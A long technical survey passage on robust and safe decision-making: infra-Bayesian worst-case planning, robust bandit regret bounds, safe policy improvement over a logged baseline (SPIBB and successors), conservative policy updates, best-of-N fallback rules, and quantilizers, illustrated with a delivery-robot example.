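On the robot's free day, half of the original weight remains under either location of the market. The offset is ½ × 80 = 40 if the market is in the north and ½ × 20 = 10 if it is in the south. The two options are now worth

regular customer: min{ 40 + ½ × 40, 10 + ½ × 40 } = 30

go south: min{ 40 + ½ × 20, 10 + ½ × 80 } = 50

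These are the values from before the toss, and the robot goes south as planned.

The plan can look bad on a free day, because if the market is in the north, the robot earns 20 when it could have had 40 for certain. The 80 that was supposed to make up for this was available only on an assigned day. The update preserves the whole plan's worst-case expected earnings, as calculated before the toss, by accepting a lower worst case on free days. A robot that faces the same toss every morning has a good reason to accept this, since it earns 50 a day on average wherever the market is. For a single toss, the robot has reason to accept it only to the extent that it has reason to stick to a plan made before the toss.

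### Learning in robust bandits

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, called arms, whose payoffs the learner finds out by trying them. Kosoy introduced a version with credal sets under the name of imprecise bandits, which later papers call robust bandits. The game has four steps:

1. Before play starts, Nature picks a true hypothesis h* from a class H. The learner knows H but not h*.
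2. In each round the learner picks an arm x.
3. Nature picks any distribution from the credal set h*(x), and can base its choice on everything that has happened.
4. The learner observes an outcome drawn from that distribution and collects the reward.

The standard of comparison is the maximin value of the true hypothesis:

V* = max over x of ( min over P in h*(x) of E_P[reward] )

Regret after T rounds is T × V* minus the learner's expected total reward. This compares the learner with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what Nature will do within it. The best policy in hindsight would be too demanding a benchmark, because in some robust MDPs every learner's regret against it grows exponentially with episode length.

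Suppose the delivery robot's class contains a vague hypothesis, under which the shortcut can yield anything from 0 to 100 a day, and a sharp one, under which it always yields 100. If the bridge is sound, both are true. The maximin value is 40 under the vague hypothesis and 100 under the sharp one, so a learner with low regret against every hypothesis in the class has to average close to 100. Appel and Kosoy note that, in general, such a learner gets about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or more.

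To achieve this, learners are pessimistic within each hypothesis and optimistic across hypotheses. The optimism comes from ordinary bandits, where a common method is to rate each arm at the highest value the data still allow and play the arm with the highest rating. If that rating is accurate, the learner has found the best arm. If it is too high, the results lower it, and this can't happen very often. A robot that follows this principle starts from the sharp hypothesis and tries the bridge. If the bridge is out, it loses 40 and goes back to the road.

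Kosoy and Pathak turn the principle into an algorithm for problems in which linear equations tie each arm to the average outcomes that Nature may produce. The learner keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible for each arm. The guess starts empty and grows only when the learner observes something outside it. If the guess allows no outcome for some arm, the learner tries that arm first. Otherwise it plays the arm with the highest worst-case reward under the guess. These worst cases tend to be too favourable because the guess leaves out some of what Nature can do.

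In the simpler version, the learner plays the chosen arm for a block of n rounds and then checks whether the average outcome fits its guess. If it does, the learner has earned at least about V* per round. If it doesn't, the learner enlarges the guess, which can happen only about log n times. An average over n rounds has an error of about 1/√n, so the blocks that fit add about T/√n to the regret in total, while each block that doesn't fit adds at most about n. A block length of T^(2/3) balances these two amounts and gives regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms.

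A better version ends a block as soon as the outcomes stray too far from the guess, which reduces regret to order √T. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes. With regret of order √T, playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average shortfall per round to a tenth. No learner can improve on this rate except by logarithmic factors, because robust bandits of this kind include a class of ordinary bandits with a known lower bound of order √T.

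Appel and Kosoy had already proved √T bounds for a broader range of problems. Their learner takes its forecasts from a simulated betting market in which every hypothesis bets against the current forecast. A true hypothesis would keep winning if the forecasts stayed far from it, and an additional, pessimistic bettor would keep winning if the forecasts overstated the reward. The market sets its forecasts so that total wealth never changes, which means no bettor can win for ever and both kinds of error stay small. The learner then randomises over actions to keep regret low under every hypothesis that roughly fits the forecast, giving less weight to those that fit badly.

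This method also covers robust MDPs that the agent has to learn by acting in them. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the regret is at most of order

H × √(S³ × A × T)

up to logarithms. The best previous bound grew faster with the number of episodes, as T^(2/3), but more slowly with the number of states. On the same reward scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once T exceeds S⁷ × A, which is 20 million episodes for 10 states and 2 actions. Since each episode starts afresh, the result does not cover traps that last beyond an episode.

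### What a learner can compute

Appel and Kosoy don't address computing time, and their algorithm for robust MDPs is not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak's √T learner does run in polynomial time, but it needs the arms to fill a ball and the possible outcomes to fill another. The equations also have to cut through the outcome ball at an angle, without merely touching its surface. Small changes to this set-up make efficient learning impossible unless widely held beliefs about NP-hard problems are wrong:

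- The outcomes form a simplex, the shape made up of all probability distributions over a finite list.
- The arms form a polytope with many corners, such as a high-dimensional cube.
- The equations contain products of the arm and the outcome.

In all three cases, planning is hard even before any learning is involved. For the simplex, Kosoy and Pathak use MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They construct a hypothesis for which the highest worst-case value of any arm is proportional to the square root of the maximum number of links between the groups. An agent that knew this hypothesis and could quickly find its best arm could therefore solve MAX-CUT quickly. So could a fast learner with low regret, because it ends up playing nearly the best arm most of the time. Learning can also be hard when planning is easy, and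 they give an example of this.

The first of these changes is the most worrying for practical use, since observations are so often modeled as a finite list of outcomes. Efficient learning is still possible if the list of arms is short, because robust bandits with finitely many arms reduce to ordinary bandits with an adversary. The standard algorithm Exp3 then achieves √T regret in polynomial time.

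### Planning for absurd disasters

A frequent objection to worst-case reasoning is that something terrible is always possible. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but it would be unreasonable to choose a policy by how it performs in that case. Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. The agent has a prior over many hypotheses, one of which can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. It learns that hypothesis and plans accordingly.

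If no action can affect a disaster, the agent does not even need to learn. Suppose the flood that closes both of the delivery robot's routes is a separate hypothesis with 5% weight, instead of another model in the robot's uncertainty set, and the original set has the other 95%. The road now scores 0.95 × 40 = 38 for the day, while the shortcut and standing still both score 0. The flood adds the same amount to every option, so it does not affect the choice.

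The agent can't ignore a disaster that depends on what it does. If the prior gives a weight of one in a thousand to a hypothesis under which crossing the bridge causes a loss of a million, the robot will stay off the bridge, because the expected loss of 1,000 is far more than it could earn there in a day. An ordinary Bayesian with the same prior would also stay off, so worst-case reasoning does not add here to the problem that both agents have with tiny probabilities of extreme stakes.

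Kosoy's reply is weaker on what counts as unlearnable. An agent can learn a coin's bias if the bias is fixed, but not if Nature resets it before every toss. If the designer gives the agent only a hypothesis that allows the bias to change, the agent assumes the worst even when the bias is fixed and a few hundred tosses would be enough to estimate it. The reply therefore holds for an agent with a rich class of hypotheses but hardly applies to one with a single wide credal set.

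### Two experiments

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, a proof of concept for decisions without states. The program stores only the corner points of each infradistribution, which are enough to compute every worst case. With a single a-measure, it should behave like a Bayesian agent, and its results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits.

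They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent consistently made the better choice. The test shows that the method can handle a world that responds to the agent's policy. It involved no learning or Knightian uncertainty, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance.

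In the interval bandit, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process chooses both probabilities again each round. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lowest possible probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and always picks arm 2, however often arm 1 gives a reward. Its expected reward is at most 0.3 a round below that of the better arm, when arm 1 is at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the experiment was certain that each arm's probability was at a particular end of its range. One that wrongly prefers arm 1 can fall short of the better arm by 0.5 a round.

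These priors are unusually bad, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also have chosen arm 2. They argue that a Bayesian has to pick some prior and the intervals do not supply one.

They call the refusal to switch correct under Knightian uncertainty, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward. But an agent can protect itself against this and still switch. Kosoy explains that there are algorithms for adversarial bandits whose total reward over T rounds falls short of the best single arm's by an amount of order √T, even if an adversary sets the rewards. Arm 2 yields at least 0.4 on average, so such an algorithm would average at least 0.4 minus an amount that shrinks towards zero as T grows. If arm 1 stayed at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4, the algorithm would average close to 0.7. A strict maximin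 agent would still reject the algorithm, because its guaranteed average is slightly lower than arm 2's.

In the **trap bandit**, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky for the whole run. In a risky world, the better arm is a trap that sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better but Knightian uncertainty over whether the world is safe. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability for a risky world, which is right in some conditions and badly wrong in others. All the agents in the table choose the arm that currently looks best to them.

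| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts on it. With the wrong prior, this hardly helped, and median regret was still 595.2. With the right prior in mostly risky worlds, the extra exploration raised median regret from 9.6 to 28.8.

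The regrets fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trap has a 1% chance of catastrophe. One pull of the trap then costs, on average,

0.3 − (0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000) = 9.6

compared with the other arm, while a pull of the worse arm in a safe world costs 0.4. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median run therefore contains a single pull of the trap. In mostly safe worlds, it contains 99 pulls of the worse arm out of 100. The Bayesian with the wrong prior pulls the trap about 63 times in its median run. Its catastrophe rate is close to the 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls, so it probably goes on until the first one shows that the world is risky.

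The difference between 9.6 and 609.6 depends on a prior that is wrong by a wide margin. A Bayesian that knows which arm is better, and gives a risky world the probability w, avoids the trap if

9.6w > 0.4(1 − w)

which means any w above 4%. With a prior of 10%, or even odds, it would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment shows that worst-case planning protects against a designer who is at least 96% sure, and wrong, that the world is safe. Such designers exist, but Bayesian methods in general do much better than the figure of 609.6 suggests.

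The comparison in mostly safe worlds is just as one-sided, but it favors the Bayesian, which has exactly the right prior (a 1% chance of a risky world), while the infra-Bayesian agent has no prior. Aryal and colleagues report no result for a Bayesian that wrongly expects a risky world with 99% probability. That agent would presumably also have avoided the better arm and lost about 40.

The trap bandit also tests Kosoy's reply, because whether the world is safe never changes during a run. The agent could learn this from experience, but it treats it as unlearnable. An optimistic learner like those behind the √T bounds would treat "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses. It would start from "safe", which guarantees 0.7 a round instead of 0.3, and pull the better arm until a catastrophe proved it wrong. In short runs it would do about as badly as the Bayesian with the wrong prior.

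In a risky world, the first catastrophe comes after 100 pulls on average, so the optimistic learner's regret levels off at about 960. In a safe world, the cautious agent's regret grows by 0.4 a round without limit and passes 960 after 2,400 rounds. The cautious agent's worst-case regret is therefore smaller than the optimistic learner's over 100 rounds (about 40 against 610) but larger over 10,000 (about 4,000 against 960). This reversal requires that the agent can continue after a catastrophe. If the first one ended the run, the optimistic learner would discover that the world was risky too late to use the information.

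## Safe policy improvement over a baseline

The agents in the trap bandit had no record of how anyone had behaved before them. Operators of a dialogue system or a gas turbine often have years of such records. Safe policy improvement uses them to find a better policy while protecting the results of the old one. The learner can't experiment. It receives a log of what the baseline policy π_b did and what followed, and must return a policy π such that

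Pr[ R(π, P) ≥ R(π_b, P) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the loss the operators will tolerate, and δ is the risk of exceeding it, measured over the logs the baseline could have produced. A learner that always returns π_b is certain to meet the condition, so the guarantee does not require any improvement.

The obvious method is to estimate an MDP from the log and adopt the policy that is best in that MDP. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, tested this on a grid of 25 squares, using 100,000 random logs. The baseline scored 0.4, and the best possible score was 0.6. The method beat the baseline on average, but fairly often it produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even from a large log. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the log only once or twice, and one lucky outcome could make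 such an action look excellent.

### Three ways to use the same log

Suppose the delivery robot's baseline picks one of three routes at random each morning, and the operators have logged 100 days:

| Route | Baseline probability | Days in the log | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.6 | 60 | 40 |
| Canal path | 0.3 | 30 | 55 |
| Bridge | 0.1 | 10 | 70 |

Each of the first two routes gives the same reward every day. The bridge now gives 100 on days when it is open and 0 when it is closed, and it was open on seven of the ten days. The obvious method would send the robot over the bridge every day. But a bridge that is open only 40% of the time has about a 5% chance of being open on seven or more days out of ten, and crossing it every day would give an average reward of 40, less than the baseline's 44.5.

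In 2015 Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh proposed testing a candidate policy on part of the log and keeping the baseline if the candidate fails. Because the baseline made the recorded choices, the test weights each record by the candidate's probability of that choice divided by the baseline's. Suppose the candidate replaces the road with the canal path, so its probabilities are 0, 0.9 and 0.1. Road days then count zero times, canal days three times and bridge days once. The estimated gain is 9 a day, but the weighted differences have a standard deviation of about 67. Even if the operators use all 100 days for the test, the 95% lower bound on the gain is

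9 − 1.645 × 67/√100 ≈ −2

and the robot keeps its baseline. It would need about 150 days to pass. In longer tasks the weights multiply, so a record of ten canal choices in a row would count 59,049 times. Laroche and colleagues note that the data this approach needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

Marek Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Yinlam Chow suggested in 2016 that the learner should maximise its worst-case gain over the baseline:

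choose π to maximise min over P in 𝒫 of [ R(π, P) − R(π_b, P) ]

If the bridge's true average could be anything from 40 to 90, the best choice is again 0, 0.9 and 0.1. A robot that crossed less often than the baseline would lose some of its gain if the bridge were worth 90, and one that crossed more often would lose some if it were worth 40. (Maximising worst-case earnings, without subtracting the baseline's, would make the robot give up the bridge altogether.)

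Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard in general. A simpler method from the same work lowers the estimated reward of each action by κ/√n, where n is how many times the action appears in the log. In Laroche and colleagues' grid experiment, it did very well on average at κ = 0.003, though some runs on small logs were catastrophic. But at 0.002 it behaved like the unprotected method, and at 0.004 the agent stayed on squares with plenty of data and ignored the goal.

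Laroche and colleagues' own method, SPIBB, copies the baseline wherever the log is thin.

### SPIBB's update

SPIBB stands for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. In each state, the update has three steps:

1. Mark every action with fewer than N records as uncertain.
2. Give each uncertain action the same probability as in the baseline.
3. Give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.

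With N = 20, only the bridge is uncertain, and it keeps its probability of 0.1. The other 0.9 goes to the canal path:

| Route | Baseline | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.6 | 0 |
| Canal path | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Bridge | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Estimated earnings rise from 47.5 to 56.5. The bridge contributes the same amount to both figures, so the gain of 9 doesn't depend on what the bridge is really worth. In a task with many states, the learner recalculates the value of every action under the new policy and repeats the update until the policy stops changing.

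A looser variant lets the learner lower an uncertain action's probability but not raise it. If the bridge had been open on only three of the ten days, the learner would then always take the canal path. The safety proof does not cover this variant, but the variant did better than the original in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments.

Another experiment varied the quality of the baseline in randomly generated MDPs with 50 states. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. When the baseline was barely better than choosing at random, the obvious method did better both on average and in its worst runs, because SPIBB was too cautious on small logs. Copying the baseline is therefore most useful when the baseline is already good.

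### Lock-in at the baseline

If the bridge really is worth 70, the SPIBB robot earns 56.5 a day instead of 70. It crosses on only one day in ten because the baseline did, however well those crossings go. Laroche and colleagues compare SPIBB to a learner that asks for help when it is unsure, but the baseline, unlike a mentor, provides only its existing behaviour.

The robot can get past this limit if its operators deploy the new policy and keep logging. After another 100 days, it will have about 20 crossings, and the next update can send it over the bridge every day. In general, an action with baseline probability p needs about N/p visits to its state to reach the threshold. If p is zero, the action never reaches it. The looser variant can also reduce an action's probability to zero after a few bad results. The original can't change the policy in a state where only one action has enough records,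 because no other action can receive that action's probability.

How long this lasts depends on N. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) used the Wet Chicken benchmark, in which a boat earns more reward the closer it gets to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over. There are 25 positions and five actions. The baseline follows a hand-written rule 90% of the time and otherwise picks an action at random, so each action other than the rule's choice has a probability of 0.02. An N of 7 performed best, and it takes about 350 visits to a state for the baseline to try one of these actions seven times there.

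SPIBB's proof requires a far larger N. Leaving out a term that credits the policy's estimated gain, the tolerated loss is

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ ) )

where V_max is the largest possible value of a policy, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. In Wet Chicken, V_max is about 20 and γ is 0.95. For ζ = 8 and δ = 0.05, Scholl and colleagues give N as 1,832,114. (The formula gives that number for δ = 0.95. For δ = 0.05 it gives about 2.07 million.) An action with probability 0.02 would reach this threshold after about 100 million visits to its state.

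A loss limit of 8 is also loose, because it would allow a score of 21.8 when the baseline scores 29.8 and a random policy scores 20.7. With N = 7, the formula allows a loss of about 4,350, but returns in the task only range from 0 to 80. So in practice N is a tuning parameter, and the evidence that SPIBB is safe at such low values of N comes from experiments.

The proof needs so much data partly because it has to cover every MDP of a given size. The required N grows with 1/ζ² and 1/(1 − γ)², so halving the tolerated loss quadruples N, and raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by 25 even if V_max stays the same. A newer bound replaces the term 2^|S| with a much smaller one but still requires about 1.2 million observations with the same settings.

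### A budget for change

SPIBB either fixes an action's probability or leaves it completely free. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this with a budget ε for each state:

Σ_a e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

The error e(s, a) shrinks as the log records an action more often, so changes to well-recorded actions use less of the error budget. Suppose the robot's budget is 0.1 and e is 1/√n, ignoring constants. It could move about 0.32 of its probability from the road to the canal path, for an estimated gain of 4.8, or about 0.22 from the road to the bridge, for an estimated gain of 6.7. It chooses the bridge and crosses on about 32% of days, compared with 10% under SPIBB. A rarely tried action can therefore gain probability, which weakens the lock-in.

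Nadjahi and colleagues described the method as provably safe, but Scholl and colleagues found errors in the proofs. The main theorem assumes that the uncertainty e grows on average by at most a factor of κ from one step to the next, for some κ below 1/γ. Scholl and colleagues' counterexample is a state with one action that leads to either of two final states with equal probability. If the log contains 100 visits to the first state, each final state has about 50, so e is about √2 times as large there as at the first state. This violates the assumption for every γ above 0.71. In randomly generated MDPs, Scholl and colleagues found no log and baseline that satisfied the assumption for any γ above 0.6.

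A second theorem avoids this assumption but requires the new policy to choose actions that are, on average, at least as good in every state, judged by the estimated values of actions under the baseline. Its proof applied an inequality for averages of independent quantities to values that the learner had computed from its estimated model. Scholl and colleagues used averages of observed returns instead, and proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

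R(π, P) ≥ R(π_b, P) − εG_max/(1 − γ)

where G_max is the largest possible return in absolute terms. The returns in each average must be independent.

In Wet Chicken, a tolerated loss of 8 corresponds to ε = 0.01. At 99% confidence, moving 10 percentage points of probability from one action to another requires about 8,100 observations of each, and moving all the probability requires about 810,000. Scholl and colleagues tested the corrected method with a baseline that scored 29.5. They also tested a version whose error estimate accounts for the variance of the returns, and an older method called DUIPI, which penalises actions with uncertain values. The table gives the average score in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

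| Steps in the log | Corrected soft method | With variance-based errors | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 |

The best possible score is 43.1. Even with a million steps, the corrected soft method closes less than a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the optimum in its worst runs. DUIPI does much better, but its guarantee depends on approximate variances and an assumed normal distribution. All the guarantees held in every run, which suggests that they are looser than necessary. When Scholl and colleagues tuned the methods for performance alone, the best of the SPIBB family was a soft version that has no safety proof and counts only increases in an action's probability against its budget.

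### Getting more from the log

Knowing how a task works can reduce the data needed. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) assumes that the designer knows which transitions share the same unknown probabilities. If the delivery robot is equally likely to slip on each of ten icy streets and has 25 records from each, the learner can pool all 250 records and pass a threshold of 200, which the records from any single street would not meet.

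Their other technique uses worst-case planning to make the learner less cautious. If the highest return possible after an action is lower than the return the agent can guarantee from that state, no optimal policy takes the action. The learner can rule it out without any data, so SPIBB no longer has to copy the baseline's probability of taking it.

Engelen and colleagues ran five benchmarks with 1,024 random seeds each, using N = 200. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on a grid and in rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Deleting actions gave a similar reduction in Taxi and Pac-Man but had no effect in the other three. Pooling also made the worst runs worse in three benchmarks, because one wrong estimate affected many states. Raising N to 1,000 suppressed this effect in rock-paper-scissors and kept the reduction in data. All the losses stayed within the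 theoretical allowance, but this is weak evidence of safety because the allowance in Taxi was about 2,895.

None of this helps if the baseline is dangerous, because SPIBB keeps copying its dangerous actions. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a shield, a filter that removes unsafe actions before the learner improves the policy. They use the log to build an interval for every transition probability, then calculate each action's worst-case chance of either entering an unsafe state before reaching a target or never reaching the target. The shield blocks an action if this chance exceeds a threshold, which was 20% in three of their benchmarks and 1% in the fourth. It also removes blocked actions from the baseline. The designer must supply a list of unsafe states and a map of which transitions are possible.

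Galesloot and colleagues ran each of the four benchmarks 1,000 times, with N = 3 or 7. The shield generally helped most on small logs. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every log size. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes. On small logs, the shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

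The width of the intervals probably explains much of this. Frozen Lake has 64 states and four actions. If each action has three possible outcomes, the 10% risk of error is spread over 768 transitions, and estimating an action's probabilities to within 0.1 takes about 480 observations. With three observations, the interval runs from 0 to 1. On the smallest logs, the protection must therefore come mainly from the designer's map and list of holes. When no action meets the threshold, the program allows the ones that come closest.

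### Departing from the baseline only where the evidence agrees

Rejecting a candidate policy as a whole can discard the parts that improve on the baseline. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for one-off decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. The learner finds the rule that does best on half of the training data, along with other rules that do nearly as well. It can abstain when these rules disagree about a patient, leaving the decision to the baseline. During training, the reward for abstaining is the average result of treating and not treating, plus a bonus. A larger bonus leads the learner to abstain more often.

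The learner produces one candidate policy for each of several bonuses. It then tests the candidates one at a time on separate data and stops at the first whose lower confidence bound shows an improvement. To keep the overall error rate at 5% across five candidates, it tests each at 1%, which raises the multiplier in the confidence bound from 1.645 to 2.326. The delivery robot would then need about 300 days of data to pass, instead of about 150.

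Sawarni and colleagues' method kept the rate of harmful changes at or below 5% in more than 2,000 simulated runs. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than a simpler learner that never abstains and both versions of Thomas and coauthors' test. With 500 or fewer, the simpler learner did better, probably in part because it had only one candidate to test.

### How far a policy may move

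Another approach limits the total change in behaviour. In conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced in 2002, the agent follows a candidate policy with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. Unlike the methods above, it needs access to the environment. Let A be the candidate's average advantage over the old policy in the states that the old policy visits, and let r_max be the largest reward, with no reward below zero. Measured per step, the gain is then at least

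αA − 2α²r_max/(1 − γ)

The second term allows for the damage the new behaviour might do by taking the agent to unfamiliar states. The guaranteed gain is largest at α = (1 − γ)A/(4r_max). Because A cannot exceed r_max, this α is at most 0.25% when the discount factor is 0.99, and in practice it will be smaller. The agent is guaranteed to improve with every update, but its behaviour changes very slowly.

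Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data to decide how far the policy may move. They start with a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π₁ that may be unsafe, and combine them by taking

min( π₁(a), β × π₀(a) )

for each action and rescaling the results to add up to one. A small β gives the safe policy and a large one the optimised policy. Records from the safe policy, reweighted to match the new one, give an estimate of how often the combined policy would break a constraint. The method raises β step by step and keeps the last value before the estimate, plus an allowance for the next, unseen case, exceeds a tolerance α that the user chooses.

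Suppose the robot's optimised policy takes the three routes with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and a delivery fails whenever the bridge is closed, which happens on 30% of days. The baseline fails on 3% of days. Ignoring sampling error, a tolerance of 10% allows β = 0.5, which gives each route a probability of one third. The robot can then cross the bridge more than three times as often as under SPIBB, because the user has accepted more failures than the baseline had. If the tolerance were 3%, the robot would have to stay with the baseline.

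The guarantee covers the average rate of violations across cases and calibration data, so it does not show that any particular action is safe. It also has an error term that depends on how much β would change if one record were different, and the proof assumes exact weights, which the program only approximates. In Prinster and colleagues' hardest test, a language model proposed sequences in a task that stood in for designing biological molecules. Without the control, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control at all, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations. Such high tolerances make sense only because an infeasible sequence does little harm in this task.

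### When best-of-N should fall back to one

Best-of-N sampling improves a language model's output without changing the model. The model writes N responses to a prompt (N now counts responses, not records), and the system returns the one that a scoring program rates highest. At N = 1 the system returns the model's only response, so N = 1 is a natural baseline.

A larger N always raises the expected score, but it can make the response worse if the scoring program is imperfect. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on 1,319 school maths problems with three language models. As N grew, the scores of the chosen responses kept rising, while the share of correct answers could peak and then fall.

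Their safe rule estimates how much each candidate N would improve quality over N = 1, with lower confidence bounds that hold for all candidates together. It picks the N with the highest bound, or falls back to N = 1 if no bound is above zero. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that with high probability the chosen N does no worse than the baseline, but the proof is asymptotic, so the guarantee is only approximate when the log is small.

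The estimates come from logged responses that the model gave at N = 1. If a fraction F of the model's responses to a prompt would score lower than the logged one, and there are no ties, best-of-N is

N × F^(N − 1)

times as likely to return that response as the model itself. This ratio is never more than N, a fact that also limits the harm best-of-N can do. For N = 8, the top response gets a weight of 8 and a middling one a weight of about 0.06, so a few records dominate the estimate. With these weights alone, 1,000 logged responses are worth about 230 for judging N = 8 and about 31 for N = 64. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the noise by also predicting the quality of responses that are not in the log, but large values of N remain the hardest to justify.

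Falling back to N = 1 does not have to be permanent. Any response that best-of-N could return could also occur at N = 1, so responses logged at the baseline keep providing evidence about larger values of N. With enough of them, the rule can find an improvement that it missed before, without anyone trying a larger N first.

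## Quantilizers

The methods in the previous section judge a policy by recorded results, such as earnings or failed deliveries. If the operators did not think to record some kind of harm, a new policy can pass every test and still do more of it than the baseline. Quantilizers are a response to this problem. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. The abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reprints, gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximiser looks for whatever earns the most, while a quantilizer would sample from the better trades a person might make.

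### Sampling from the top of a distribution

The designer supplies a base distribution B over actions, a proxy utility U that estimates how good each action is, and a fraction q. The q-quantilizer then takes three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by U, best first.
2. It goes down the list until the actions so far have a total probability of q under B.
3. It draws one of these actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities under B.

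An action above the cut-off gets probability B(a)/q, and an action below it gets zero. If an action straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability above the cut-off counts. At q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that the base distribution could produce.

The delivery robot's old software can serve as a base distribution, with estimated earnings as the proxy:

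| Route | Estimated earnings | Base (q = 1) | q = 0.4 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 70 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Canal path | 55 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Road | 40 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 47.5 | 58.75 | 62.5 | 70 |

SPIBB kept the bridge at 0.1 because the log contained only ten crossings. A quantilizer treats the estimates as accurate, however few records support them, and guards instead against harm that isn't counted in the earnings.

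The proof is one line. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. No action has a probability above B(a)/q, so

E_π[c] = Σ_a π(a) c(a) ≤ Σ_a (B(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × E_B[c]

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The bound holds for any U, even a proxy that ranks the most harmful actions first, and no one needs to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if the person choosing can't recognise rot.

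### The worst-case problem behind the procedure

Suppose the designer knows only that harm is non-negative and that it averages at most h under the base distribution. For any policy π, let t be the largest density ratio, the most by which π multiplies the probability of any action:

t = max over a of π(a)/B(a)

By the argument above, expected harm under π is at most t × h. Nature can reach that figure by putting all the harm on the action with the largest ratio. If this action is a*, its harm can be as high as h/B(a*) without breaking the limit on the base distribution, and π then suffers π(a*) × h/B(a*) = t × h. So

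max over c of E_π[c] = t × h

If π ever takes an action that B never takes, t is infinite and so is the worst-case harm.

A maximin designer chooses π to maximise E_π[U] − t × h. For any fixed t, no action can have a probability above t × B(a). The highest score comes from giving the best action its full allowance, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. The designer still has to choose q, by maximising

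(average U of the q-quantilizer) − h/q

Suppose the robot's earnings leave out damage to other people's property, which averages at most 5 a day under the old software. The guaranteed results are 42.5 for the base distribution, 46.25 for q = 0.4, 37.5 for q = 0.2 and 20 for q = 0.1, so q = 0.4 is the best choice. A robot that crossed the bridge every day would have the highest estimated earnings, but if all the damage happens at the bridge, each crossing costs 50.

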